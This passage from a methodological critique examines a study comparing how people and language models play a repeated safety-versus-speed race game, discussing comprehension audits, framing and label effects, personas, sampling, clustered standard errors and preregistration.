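The table therefore shows how often companies in each position chose Unsafe, but not whether their position affected the choice. The published uncertainty ranges don't settle this, and they are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if decisions from the same race were independent. Pham and colleagues suggest comparing companies with the same past choices, or assigning those histories at random. This would be much easier with models than with people, because a researcher could give a model two prompts that differ only in how far the rivals have advanced and see whether its next choice changes.

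## Whether the models understood the game

A language model can give a valid answer in every round of the race without understanding the race. The game engine accepts Safe or Unsafe whether the model estimated its chances, misread the score or was biased toward one of the two words. Because each choice changes the situation in the next round, a single misreading can alter the rest of the race.

Suppose two Conditional Safe players, companies A and B, race each other for nine rounds. Without errors, both would choose Safe throughout. But in round three, A misreads B's last choice as Unsafe and copies it. Both read the history correctly after that, but because each copies the other's last choice, they take turns choosing Unsafe from round four, starting with B, until the race ends. They choose Unsafe in 7 of their 18 decisions, or 39% instead of 0%. A finishes half a step ahead and wins the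 whole prize, with a 40% chance of a setback at the 90% cap. All 18 answers are well formed, and the trajectories look like two players retaliating against each other.

Pham and colleagues argue that researchers should test whether a model can follow the game before they interpret its choices. They checked that the game engine applied the rules correctly, asked a model questions about the game, and changed how the game was presented to see whether the choices stayed the same.

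### The comprehension audit

The comprehension audit consists of 41 questions, each testing a single skill. The researchers asked the numerical questions directly, in a paraphrase, and with the result of a verified calculation shown. They also reversed the order of the options in multiple-choice questions. This produced 685 answers.

| Skill | What it involves | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling rules | Stating a rule of the race | 97.4% |
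| One-round payoffs | Finding what a pair of choices pays | 100% |
| Scoring the end | Working out the result of a finished race | 53.3% |
| Rebuilding the state | Working out the current state, such as a player's own risk | 37.0% |
| Updating the state | Working out what the next choices change | 22.2% |
| Expected payoff | Weighing possible earnings by their probabilities | 16.7% |
| All questions | | 59.1% |

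All the answers came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It is not one of the seven models that Pham and colleagues compared with people, and is older than them, so the audit doesn't measure how well those seven understood the race. It does show that a model can state the rules almost perfectly and still fail to apply them, which is a reason for caution about the method. Pham and colleagues say the audit must come before any interpretation of behaviour, but they did not run it on the models whose behaviour they interpret.

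Some of Qwen's errors were arithmetic errors. When the researchers showed it the result of the calculation, its accuracy rose from 52.1% to 75.6%, though about a quarter of its answers were still wrong. Only 32.1% of the answers followed the required one-line format, but this does not explain the errors, because the researchers scored formatting separately and their program could extract a value from every answer.

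Reversing the order of the options never changed an answer in the seven pairs of questions that tested this. Paraphrasing the question changed the model's answer in 12 of 41 pairs, but only three of these changes were between a right answer and a wrong one. In the other nine pairs, both answers were presumably wrong, since most such questions have only one right answer.

The 685 answers also contain less information than their number suggests, because they are repeated answers to the same 41 questions. Two of the lowest scores, 22.2% and 16.7%, equal two-ninths and one-sixth, simple fractions that a model would produce if it gave the same few right answers every time. Each score may therefore depend on a handful of questions. The large gap between recalling rules and using them is more reliable than the exact percentages.

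It is less clear how much these failures would matter in a race. Every prompt includes the public state of the race, so a player has little need to reconstruct it from memory. But to choose well, a player must work out how a choice would change that state and what the change is worth, and Qwen scored lowest on these two skills.

A player can also do well without any calculation. Claude Opus 5 seems to have chosen Unsafe when the stated risk was low and Safe when it was high, which is close to the most profitable pattern in self-play. A simple habit would produce the same pattern, so the choices alone can't show whether the model worked out the payoffs or reacted to the size of a number in the prompt.

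### State tracking in newer models

More capable models are much better at following a game, although they still make errors over several moves. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) gave four models the formal rules of 35 games, including chess and checkers, and compared their answers with an exact simulator. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly predicted the whole position after one move in 95.6% of cases, compared with 31.3% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

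When the models had to work out the position after five moves, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell to 73.4% and Llama's to 13.3%. If Gemini had an independent 95.6% chance of getting each move right, it would get all five right about 80% of the time, so most of its decline could come from small errors adding up. The race is easier because its state is a few numbers instead of a chessboard, and because a model starts each round from a correct record. But a choice based on an error still affects later rounds, as in the example of companies A and B.

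Gemini 2.5 Pro is older than the Gemini models in the race, and *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) reports that newer and more powerful models are much less prone to simple tracking errors. However, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts tracking problems into four levels of difficulty, and none of the existing models it tested, including closed frontier models, reliably solved the third level, which involves long sequences in which a variable's new value depends on its old one. A nine-round race with a few running totals is much less demanding, so this result gives little reason to think that a frontier model would lose track of it.

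A model's training also matters, along with its size and release date. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) offered 20 models choices between gambles and found that the models fell into two groups. "Reasoning" models mostly chose the gamble with the higher average payoff, and the order and wording of the options hardly affected their choices. "Conversational" models were less consistent and more sensitive to order and wording. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model in the audit, was in the conversational group, while a version of it trained for mathematics was in the reasoning group. A reasoning model of the same size might therefore have done much better on the audit.

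But this advantage may depend on how the researchers present the odds. Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated probabilities with a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes. The best-known reasoning models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.1, changed their choices only moderately, but most of the open reasoning models shifted much further away from the option with the higher average. In the race, the prompt states the risk cap, but a player's actual risk also depends on its own past choices. The comparison with the race is loose because Ge and colleagues' gambles had no opponent and came from only three basic pairs.

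A model may understand the game even if its choice never changes with the state. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) measures how often a model's action stays the same when the state of the game changes. In Liar's Dice, a Qwen model's action stayed the same at 24% to 28% of decision points, depending on its opponent. The reference player's action stayed the same at 15% to 22% of them in the same games, which suggests that the state often makes no difference to the right move. The Always Safe strategy also makes the same choice in every state, and at the higher caps it does well against another Safe player. GPT-5-nano's low and nearly constant unsafe rate could therefore come from a reasonable policy, a misunderstanding of the game or a tendency to avoid the word "Unsafe".

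### Showing the model the arithmetic

If poor arithmetic were the main thing distorting a model's choices, supplying the right figures should improve its play. Pham and colleagues tested this by adding a "decision card" to the prompt. The card had one row for each of the four combinations of choices by the two companies, showing how it would affect the player's immediate payoff, progress and risk. It did not reveal the opponent's next move or when the race would end. Pham and colleagues do not name the model that played these races.

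| Prompt | Races | Unsafe rate, all rounds | 95% interval | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30 | 52.0% | 48.0% to 55.9% | 42.77 |
| With decision card | 30 | 60.8% | 51.2% to 67.9% | 42.21 |

The unsafe rate rose by 8.8 percentage points. The two intervals overlap, but that alone does not rule out a real difference. If the two sets of races are treated as independent, the data are compatible with an increase of roughly zero to 18 points. Both conditions contain 558 decisions, but the interval is about twice as wide with the card, so the races with the card probably differed more from one another.

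Most of the difference arose after the first round. Only 2 of the 60 first-round choices (3.3%) changed. In later rounds, the players had seen each other's moves, so a small initial effect may have grown through their responses.

With the card, the model's mean payoff fell slightly, and under both prompts it was well below the 59 units that two players earn on average by always choosing Safe. The card may have failed to help because it showed the immediate advantages of Unsafe but not how the opponent might respond or what the final prize was worth after allowing for the risk. Correct figures about a single round can draw attention to the immediate gain without helping the player plan the race.

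Other games provide similar evidence. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of safety scenarios based on game theory, found that stating the payoffs explicitly moved models towards self-interested choices. When the researchers removed the stories and gave only the payoffs of 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas, models chose to betray, which is the equilibrium choice, 91% of the time on average. A table of payoffs therefore helps models with arithmetic but may also lead them to recognise what sort of problem they are facing.

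### Changing the story

Pham and colleagues next presented the game through eight different stories without changing its rules. They also replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. They again used a Qwen model, with its temperature (the setting that controls random variation in the output) set to zero. The model played 768 races and made 13,680 decisions.

In a story about technology, the model never chose Unsafe at any of the three risk caps. In the other stories, its unsafe rate ranged from 0% to about 33%. The rate did not show the steep fall at high risk that the evolutionary model predicts, and the story had a more visible effect on it than the cap did.

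Matching races began with the same choice whatever the story, and differences appeared only in later rounds. To separate a story's direct effect from the effects of earlier choices, the researchers also took saved states from past races and asked the model for a new choice that had no consequences. The largest difference between a story and the abstract version of the game was 16.7 percentage points in these replays and 34.0 points in complete races. This would fit an effect that builds up as players respond to each other, but the researchers warn that the two figures measure different things and are not directly comparable.

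Other researchers have found larger effects of context. In *Framing the Game*, Robinson and Burden (2025) had a language model write stories based on a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, 100 for each combination of topic, setting and relationship between the players. Three models then decided what to do in each story. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in 26% of the stories about sport and 75% of those about global politics in the 21st century. In stories about allies in fifth-century politics, OpenAI's GPT-4o cooperated 98% of the time when the story was set in the real world and 37% when it was set in an imaginary one.

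These stories deliberately left out the payoffs, which makes the results harder to interpret. A model had to infer from the description how good or bad each outcome was, and could reasonably rate a lost match differently from a failed alliance. So the stories may have changed the game as well as its presentation. Pham and colleagues kept the same rules and payoffs in their stories, which better isolates the effect of presentation, but they tested a much weaker model.

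Changing a game's story sometimes makes little difference. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) studied a public goods game, in which players decide how much to pay into a shared fund. It retold the game as a community project and concluded that the story did not significantly alter the models' core behaviour. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 93.5% of its money under the original wording and 94.0% under the new one. But for OpenAI's o1-mini, the share of players who contributed nothing fell from 69.3% to 45.7%, a substantial change, though o1-mini remained much less cooperative than Llama.

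### Neutral letters for Safe and Unsafe

In the tests with P and Q, the story's effect depended on which letter meant Safe, even though the rules and payoffs were the same. When P meant Safe, the model's choices in six of the stories differed from its choices in the abstract version, but the story made no difference when Q meant Safe.

A preference for one of the letters could contribute to this. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* found that under some conditions its models favoured the action labelled A, even when the researchers listed it second. A model with a similar bias towards Q might keep choosing option Q for reasons unrelated to safety.

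Pham and colleagues do not draw a firm conclusion, and they admit several flaws in the experiment. They decided which letter meant Safe by whether a repetition had an odd or even number, instead of running both versions with the same random seeds, so the meaning of the letters varied along with other features of the races. The model also failed the comprehension test for this version of the game, updating the state correctly 12.5% of the time and scoring the end correctly 17.2% of the time. The researchers conclude that the prompt affected the model's output, but that the output should not be called informed play. Because a model gives nearly the same answer every time at a temperature of zero, the 768 races probably provide much less evidence than 768 independent races would.

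*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tests the effect of labels more clearly, using the Prisoner's Dilemma. When the options were named Cooperate and Defect, the larger models cooperated nearly 100% of the time, even after the researchers changed the payoffs and the task description. When the researchers changed only the names, to Circle and Square, all four models chose a mixture of the two options. Each condition had only a few runs per model, but a change that large should be visible even in a small sample.

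The order of the options can also matter. Robinson and Burden showed the models every story twice, once with the labels A and B swapped. This changed the decision in 15% of cases for Llama and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in 21% for GPT-4o. The effect may be smaller in newer models. In GT-HarmBench, changing the order lowered the scores of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet by 3 to 6 percentage points.

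Experimenters can reduce the influence of option labels by varying them. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* shuffled the order of the options and labelled them with one of six pairs of letters, drawn at random for each trial. A model may still prefer some letters, but that preference should not consistently favour one action.

Pham and colleagues did not run their tests of stories and letters on the seven models they compared with people. Those models might play the same way if their options were called P and Q, or their rates might change as much as cooperation did with Circle and Square. People also saw the words Safe and Unsafe, so researchers would have to repeat the experiments with both people and models using neutral labels to measure the words' effect.

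### Personas

Telling a model what kind of decision-maker it was had a much larger effect than adding the decision card. Pham and colleagues adapted six personas for the executive in charge of each company from the gambles offered to people. The most cautious persona corresponds to the certain payment and the most daring to the riskiest gamble. Seven models played as all six personas, and five of these were among the seven models that the researchers compared with people.

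| Model | Rise in unsafe rate from most cautious to most daring persona, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 50.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.6 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 98.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98.3 |

These figures are based on 360 players per persona for each model, except Gemini 3 Flash, which had 330. GPT-5.4-nano almost never chose Unsafe with one persona and almost always chose it with the other, although its unsafe rate without a persona was close to the human rate. The persona affected the two nano models far more than the risk did, since their unsafe rates were nearly the same at the lowest and highest caps. The persona's effect remained large in the three models for which the researchers ran a regression that also included the cap.

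The rise was steady for five of the models, while the two nano models dipped by less than a point at the second persona before rising. The same persona sentence changed some models' unsafe rates more than others'. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest unsafe rate of the seven with the most cautious persona, but with the most daring one its rate was within 1.3 points of the highest. GPT-5-nano went from fifth place to last. The ranking of models by unsafe rate therefore depends on which persona the researchers choose.

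These results are not directly comparable with people's attitudes to risk, even though both use the same six levels. The human participants chose their own gamble before the race, and that choice hardly predicted how often they played Unsafe. The researchers chose the model's persona and repeated it in the prompt throughout the race. A model that takes more risks after reading that its executive likes risk is following an instruction, and it follows the opposite instruction just as readily, so neither result reveals a lasting preference of its own.

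A large effect is also unsurprising because the personas describe how willing someone is to take risks, and the race then offers options called Safe and Unsafe. Giving a model a persona therefore comes close to telling it which option to pick. A fairer counterpart to the human measure would offer the model the six gambles without a persona, then test whether its choice predicts how it plays the race. Ge and colleagues did something similar to the first step when they inferred a model's attitude to risk from its choices between gambles.

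Personas that are less directly about the choice can have much weaker effects. Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 characters for *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, each with a name, an age and a short life story. They included a forgiving psychology student and a car salesman who cares about his own profit. Four small open models played these characters in 15-round games of a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, talking to their partner before each choice. Two of the models, phi4 and Ministral 3, cooperated in every round of most games despite the range of characters. The other two, both Gemma models from Google, varied more. Characters whose main trait was openness to new experience exploited their partner most often, but only two of the 20 were in this group, including a student who loves risk.

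The partner in these games was always GPT-4.1 mini, which had instructions about how to talk but no fixed strategy. Its tendency to cooperate may have hidden some of the differences between personas. A partner with a fixed strategy would have made each persona's effect easier to measure.

Models can also follow an assigned personality less closely when a game is repeated. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) gave pairs of models cooperative or selfish personalities in four games. Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, had followed these personalities rigidly, but it did so less in repeated games, where pairs with cooperative personalities no longer always cooperated in the final round.

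## Who and what was sampled

The 340 people who completed the race experiment each played one race. Each model played 30 races against itself, producing 60 trajectories. The human sample therefore shows how people differ, while a model's sample shows how its play varies between runs. This affects how precise the unsafe rates are and whether the data support the claim in the title of Pham and colleagues' paper that people are more diverse than models.

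### The people who finished

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, and more than a quarter of them did not complete the experiment.

| | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited | 147 | 128 | 196 | 471 |
| Failed the comprehension test | 7 | 4 | 16 | 27 |
| Ran out of time outside the race | 39 | 15 | 33 | 87 |
| Left before the first task | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
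| Found no opponent in time | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Were in a race that one player abandoned | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Completed the experiment | 97 | 104 | 139 | 340 |

Participants had five attempts at the comprehension test, and those who failed all five could not play. The human figures therefore describe people who could answer questions about the rules, at least after some practice. The seven models took no such test before playing, so a model that misunderstood the rules would still be in the data.

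This filter probably had little effect on the average human unsafe rate, which was 58.4% from round two on. With the 27 people who failed included, the average would have been about 61.5% if they had always chosen Unsafe and about 54.1% if they had always chosen Safe, ignoring how their opponents would have responded. More data is missing because people ran out of time. If they too had all played one way, the average could have been as low as 44% or as high as 69%. Such extremes are unlikely, but nobody knows how these people would have played.

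In the 10% group, 27% of recruits ran out of time, compared with 12% in the 60% group. That difference is too large to be due to chance, and it is hard to see why a lower risk cap would make people slower. The groups probably differed in ways other than the cap, as the available background data also suggest.

| | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates listed for data collection | 11 November 2024, 30 July 2025 | 25 June, 15 July 2024 | 15 August, 31 October 2024 |
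| From South Africa | 69% | 23% | 43% |
| From Poland | 7% | 13% | 12% |
| From elsewhere | 24% | 64% | 46% |
| Most common gamble | Gamble 1 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 3 |

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited the groups at different times, so participants were not randomly assigned to a cap. Differences between the people in each group may therefore partly explain any difference in results between caps. They could also hide an effect of the cap, if the people who faced the higher risk were already more inclined to choose Unsafe.

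Nationality alone probably doesn't explain much of the extra Unsafe play at the 10% cap. In the simplest regression, South Africans had about 16% higher odds of choosing Unsafe than participants who were neither South African nor Polish, but the difference was not significant. Given the mix of nationalities, an effect of that size would account for about 2 of the 8 percentage points of difference in Unsafe play between the 10% and 60% caps. An effect at the upper end of the 95% interval would account for about 5.

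The regressions can adjust for participants' recorded background, but not for everything else that may have changed between June 2024 and July 2025. The 10% group was also unusual in its gambles, where its most common choice was the certain payment, yet it had the highest unsafe rate in the race. Randomly assigning participants to the three caps during the same period would have prevented systematic differences between the groups.

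Differences in who was playing are less of a problem when comparing the models' results across caps, because the same model played at all three. Such differences can't explain a change in its unsafe rate unless the company behind the model altered it between runs.

### What repeated runs represent

With a fixed prompt and fixed settings, a language model has some probability of answering Safe and some of answering Unsafe. The program picks an answer at random according to those probabilities, so two runs can differ. The die that ends the race adds more variation, but only after round five. Running more races gives a better estimate of how this model plays with this prompt, but no information about other models and little about the same model with a different prompt.

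Running the same model many times would be most like having one person play the race again and again with no memory of earlier races. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) makes this comparison about ratings of spelling. Its human ratings came from people with different backgrounds, but asking the same model several times, as it did, is more like asking one person repeatedly.

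*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), which is about using models in place of people to evaluate explanations of AI systems, separates the two kinds of variation with a standard formula:

total variance = average variance within each person + variance between people's averages.

Suppose half the members of a group always choose Unsafe and the other half always choose Safe, while in a second group every member tosses a coin to decide. If Unsafe is coded as 1 and Safe as 0, the variance of a single choice is 0.25 in both groups. That variance comes entirely from differences between people in the first group and from chance within each person in the second. A researcher who sees only one choice per person can't tell the groups apart. Repeated runs of one model measure only the variation within that model, so they can't show whether it reproduces the differences between people.

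The race experiment doesn't separate these terms very well for people either, because each person played only once. From round two on, participants' individual unsafe rates had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. Because most races are short, it would still have been about 19 points if every participant had had the same 58% chance of choosing Unsafe in every round. Chance alone would therefore account for more than half of the observed variance. This estimate is rough, since people's choices depended on earlier rounds, but it shows that a wide spread of individual rates is weak evidence of lasting differences between people. Some of the remaining variance must also come from facing different opponents.

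A very low or very high average unsafe rate also limits how far individual rates can spread. If the probability of choosing Unsafe in each round were 14%, about GPT-5-nano's average, the spread due to chance would be about 30% smaller than if it were 58%. A model that always chooses Unsafe has no spread. Pham and colleagues point out that people's rates cover almost the whole range at every cap, while each model's rates stay in a narrow band. For the models with extreme averages, the averages themselves explain part of this difference.

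### The claim that people are more diverse

Pham and colleagues base their claim partly on the finding that people appeared in all eleven groups of similar trajectories, while most models were concentrated in a few. But they compare hundreds of different people with repeated runs of one model at a time. Even if each model played exactly like one of the participants, the people as a group would look more diverse than any single model.

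The human sample is also more likely to include rare patterns because it is larger, with 340 trajectories compared with 60 for each model. If 2% of a population's trajectories follow some pattern, a sample of 340 would almost certainly include at least one, while a sample of 60 would do so about 70% of the time. If both copies of a model always play alike, its 60 trajectories amount to 30, each counted twice, and the chance falls to 45%.

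The clustering method's minimum group size of 15 also affects people and models differently, because it is 4.4% of the human sample but 25% of a single model's. A pattern that only Claude Sonnet 5 used would therefore form its own group only if it appeared in at least a quarter of that model's trajectories. Otherwise, the method would leave those trajectories unassigned or merge them into another group.

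On other tasks, there is good evidence that one model's answers vary less than people's. *CogGym* (2026) compared people's answers with repeated runs of several models at a temperature of 1, a setting that leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. GPT-5.2's runs recovered 72% of the human variability, compared with 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% for Google's open model Gemma 4 and 10% for Claude Opus. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), a model trained to predict people's answers in social science studies had a narrower spread than people on 92.4% of the outcomes in one dataset, with a standard deviation typically about half of theirs.

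Raising the temperature doesn't necessarily make a model's answers vary. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), people and a model rated ability after reading sentences with "only" or "even". The model gave the highest possible rating in every "only" trial, even at a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature spreads out the probabilities a model already has, but if nearly all the probability is on one answer, repeated sampling will keep returning it.

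Pham and colleagues are probably right that a typical model's runs vary less than a typical group of people. Their data can't establish whether the model varies less than one person would over 30 races, or whether models as a group vary less than people as a group. For unsafe rates, it seems doubtful that models as a group vary less. The seven models' averages over the first five rounds ranged from 17% to 83%, and if Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's is taken as 78%, the middle of its possible range, those averages alone have a standard deviation of about 26 points. A population with equal numbers of the seven models would therefore have a spread at least as wide as the 24 points found among people. Its members could still follow fewer patterns of play, since a wide spread needs only some very safe players and some very unsafe ones.

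### Fairer comparisons of diversity

The simplest improvement would use the existing data. Researchers could draw ten human pairs at random from each cap, giving 60 trajectories arranged like a model's, and count how many groups they cover. Repeating this a thousand times would show how often 60 people are as concentrated as Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5-nano. Ideally, researchers would also form the groups again each time from equal numbers of trajectories, because the original groups reflect the larger human sample. People would probably still cover more groups than most models, but the difference would be smaller and easier to interpret.

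Even with equal samples, one side would consist of many people and the other of one model. Experimenters could address this by having the same people play ten or more races each, against different opponents, and comparing how much one person varies between races with how much one model does. The order of the races would matter only for people, because they would learn and get tired along the way, whereas a model starts each race afresh. Withholding the results until the end could limit this effect, although participants would still see each race as it happened.

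Another option is to compare a population of people with a population of models. Simulated participants that all come from one model share the same knowledge, which makes it hard to get varied answers from them. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) therefore used several models in a task of listing words that begin with a given letter.

But different models can also give similar answers. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) asked people and models to rate emotions and found an average correlation of 0.72 between pairs of models and 0.47 between models and people. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), combining several models' answers brought them closer to the range of human judgements about how likely something was, but the remaining gap was still larger than the gap between two groups of people. Models seem to differ more in the race than in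 these tasks, perhaps because their training data doesn't identify any answer in the race as correct or polite.

It is also unclear what a population of models would represent. Prolific's participants are separate people whom a researcher can count and describe, even though they aren't a random sample of humanity. The researchers chose the seven models, which come from three companies. Two of them may share much of their training, and a different selection could have a very different average and spread. Adding personas would produce more variety, but the persona largely determined the unsafe rate in the race, so the researchers would be choosing the variety that the experiment was supposed to measure.

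### Why ten races are a small sample

The number of choices in an experiment can make its sample look larger than it is. Three companies that race for 8.5 rounds make about 25 choices, but those choices influence one another. If one company opens with Unsafe, the others may copy it or try to catch up, which can make the whole race less safe. If all three open with Safe, they may keep choosing it. In the extreme case where the first round decides everything that follows, each race provides only one independent result.

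Pham and colleagues state that the race is their main independent unit, yet the intervals they publish for races with three to five players treat every choice as independent. With three GPT-5.4-nano companies at the 10% cap, for example, 84.3% of 255 choices were Unsafe. The standard formula gives a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.843 × 0.157 ÷ 255) = 0.045,

or ±4.5 percentage points. But the 255 choices came from only ten races. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the variance by the design effect:

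design effect = 1 + (choices per race − 1) × within-race correlation.

The within-race correlation measures how much more alike two choices from the same race are than two from different races. A correlation of 0 means the choices are effectively independent, and 1 means every choice in a race is the same. With an average of 25.5 choices per race and an assumed correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 24.5 × 0.3 = 8.35. Multiplying the margin of error by the square root of this, about 2.9, widens it to about ±13 points.

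| Within-race correlation | Independent choices that 255 choices are worth | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 255 | ±4.5 points |
| 0.1 | 74 | ±8.3 points |
| 0.17 | 49 | ±10.1 points |
| 0.3 | 31 | ±12.9 points |

Even these margins are too narrow, because the multiplier of 1.96 is meant for a large number of races. For ten races, a better multiplier is 2.26, which raises the last margin to about ±15.

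The true correlation for these races is unknown, but other data give some idea of what is plausible. In the preregistered regression on the human data, pairs' general tendencies to choose Unsafe had a standard deviation of 0.81 in log odds, which implies a within-pair correlation of about 0.17. For the Qwen model that played with and without a decision card, the published intervals suggest a correlation of about 0 without the card and 0.18 with it, if the researchers calculated those intervals by race. The correlation can therefore vary with the prompt even for the same model, so researchers need to estimate it for each set of races. A correlation of 0.3 is higher than these figures, though copies of a model that closely follow each other's moves could reach it.

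Some of the models' results are much less certain if choices within the same race are correlated. In two-player races, GPT-5.4-nano's unsafe rate was 7 to 8 points lower at the middle cap than at the other two. The rate at each cap comes from ten races, with about 186 choices in total. Its margin of error is about ±7 points if the choices were independent and ±14 if the correlation was 0.17, so the lower rate at the middle cap may be due to chance. Gemini 3 Flash's rate fell by 46 points between the lowest and highest caps, which is too large a difference to be due to chance.

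Results of exactly 100% can look more certain than they are. At the 10% cap, two Gemini models never chose Safe in ten races each. That result is compatible with a model choosing Safe at least once in up to about 26% of its races, because at that rate the chance of seeing no Safe choice in ten races is 0.74^10, or about 5%. Treating the 186 choices as independent would give an upper limit of 1.6% of choices being Safe, which could wrongly suggest that races with a Safe choice are very rare.

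Running each model more often can provide more independent draws, but it doesn't make up for testing few models. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) asked ten models to divide a sum of money, 150 times in each condition. Each request was separate, so the answers can count as independent draws, unlike choices within a race. But a small p-value then means only that one model's answers differ between two prompts by more than would be expected by chance. It doesn't show that models in general respond this way, because the study tested only ten.

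### Money, opponents and versions

People played the race for real money. Models were not paid, so their prize was only a number in the prompt. Polachek and colleagues' experiment shows how this difference can matter. It used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and neither gets anything if the other refuses. The human data came from an earlier study in Northeast India, where 916 people played for between 20 and 20,000 rupees, the largest sum being worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. People offered a smaller share as the stakes rose.

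Only one of the ten models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, also lowered its offers steadily, and it offered much less than people did throughout. The researchers could add a stake of 200,000 rupees because they had no one to pay. A model's reaction to that number may depend on how texts describe large sums, while a person who might lose several months' wages has another reason to be careful. In the race, the stakes for people were small, so payment may explain less of the difference between people and models. Adding an unpaid human group that played for points would show how much of the difference payment explains.

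People and models also faced different opponents. Each participant played another person, who might be more cautious or aggressive than they were, while each model played itself. Self-play makes ties more common and protects a mostly safe model such as GPT-5-nano from faster rivals. A person who started out playing safe might have met a faster rival and become less safe in response. The published rates therefore cover only these two pairings, and nobody has measured how people and models would play against each other in this race.

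People may also change their play when they know that their opponent is a model. Teo (2026) reviewed fifteen studies of models in strategic games in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*. In one, people played a game in which each player tries to pick a certain fraction of the average number picked. They picked significantly lower numbers, closer to the equilibrium, against models than against other people. Most of the fifteen studies compared models with human results from earlier research, and two had no human data. The race comparison is better than many of these because the models played under the same payoffs and risk caps as the participants, but it still combines two experiments from different years.

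*Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) recommends giving people and models similar tasks and instructions. The race only partly followed this advice. People read four pages of instructions, took a test, had two minutes for each decision and could remember the whole race. A model's prompt gave the public state and the choices from the previous round. A model could infer from the state how often its opponent had chosen Unsafe, but not necessarily in what order. It might therefore lack the information to detect that an opponent always retaliated after one round, which a person could notice.

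Models also change or disappear. The version of Gemini 3 Flash in the race was a preview, which the company may replace at any time, and researchers did not reach all the models through the same service. Pham and colleagues therefore limit each result to the version, prompt, settings, provider and period they tested. If a company withdraws a model, no one else can repeat the races with it, whereas researchers can expect a new group of people recruited from Prolific to be broadly similar to the first.

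The full instructions, payoffs and human results of the race have been public since the summer of 2026, so newer models may also have been trained on them. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, lists this kind of exposure among the threats to psychological research on models, because a model that has seen a test in its training data may recognise it instead of responding to its content. A later model's choices could come closer to people's simply because its training data included the human results.

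### What to fix in advance

Researchers should first decide what claim they want to make. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, distinguishes between describing how a model behaves, using it to simulate people, and using it to explain human thinking, and asks for stronger evidence for each successive use. Lin also requires evidence that the same score means the same thing for people and models before anyone compares their averages. Psychologists can test this statistically for questionnaires with many items, but the race has only one kind of choice. The closest substitute would be to give both groups the same comprehension test and the same variations in wording, and check that they respond similarly.

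For the race, people and models should take the same entry test, with the same number of attempts and a fixed rule for those who fail. The researchers could then report the results with and without those who failed. They should assign people to the three caps at random during the same weeks. People and models should also play against the same scripted opponents, such as Always Safe, Always Unsafe and the two conditional strategies, to separate the player's effect on the results from the opponent's. Races between people and models could come next, with half of the participants knowing what they are playing against.

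Researchers should choose the number of races based on the precision they want. For a margin of ±5 points around an unsafe rate near 50%, in two-player races that last nine rounds on average, they need about 83 races at each cap if the within-race correlation is 0.17, and about 130 if it is 0.3. The human experiment had between 49 and 70 pairs per cap, and the models' baseline had ten races. Reaching 130 would be expensive with people but fairly cheap with most of the models in the study. The report should give the number of races and the estimated correlation, as Lin recommends, so readers can check the margins.

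If the study asks about diversity, the plan should also name the measure and use equal numbers of trajectories. Without a named measure, researchers could try several clustering methods and report the one that separates people from models most clearly. Pham and colleagues similarly count their own results as confirmatory only if they fixed the model, prompt, settings, number of races and exclusion rules beforehand, and they label their two-player baseline as descriptive.

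A stopping rule matters more in studies of models than in studies of people. Each additional human participant costs money, which discourages researchers from adding participants until they get the result they want. Another hundred races with a small model may cost very little. If there is no real difference, a researcher who checks the p-value after every ten races and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05 will still find a significant one far more than 5% of the time.

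## Comparisons in other repeated games

If the race results reflect how people and models handle risk in general, similar differences should appear in other repeated games. Some do. In several games, models and people choose an option about equally often but respond differently to what has just happened. Other results vary by game, including whether models are more cautious than people and whether they respond less to the stakes than people do.

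### Foraging in pairs

In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a game that 764 people had played in an earlier experiment. A player looks for food at one of nine locations. Location *x* is worth *x*² points, so location 3 is worth 9 and location 7 is worth 49. But a predator is more likely to attack at higher-numbered locations, and the player loses 10 points if attacked. Players know the rewards but have to learn the risk from experience. They face two predators, one more dangerous than the other.

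Each player makes 120 choices alone and then 60 with a partner. Partners choose at the same time, and the pair goes to the midpoint between their choices. Each partner then receives the gain or loss at that location.

All the agents were copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers ran 100 agents without a persona and 800 with a risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking persona. The table covers the second half of the choices that players made alone.

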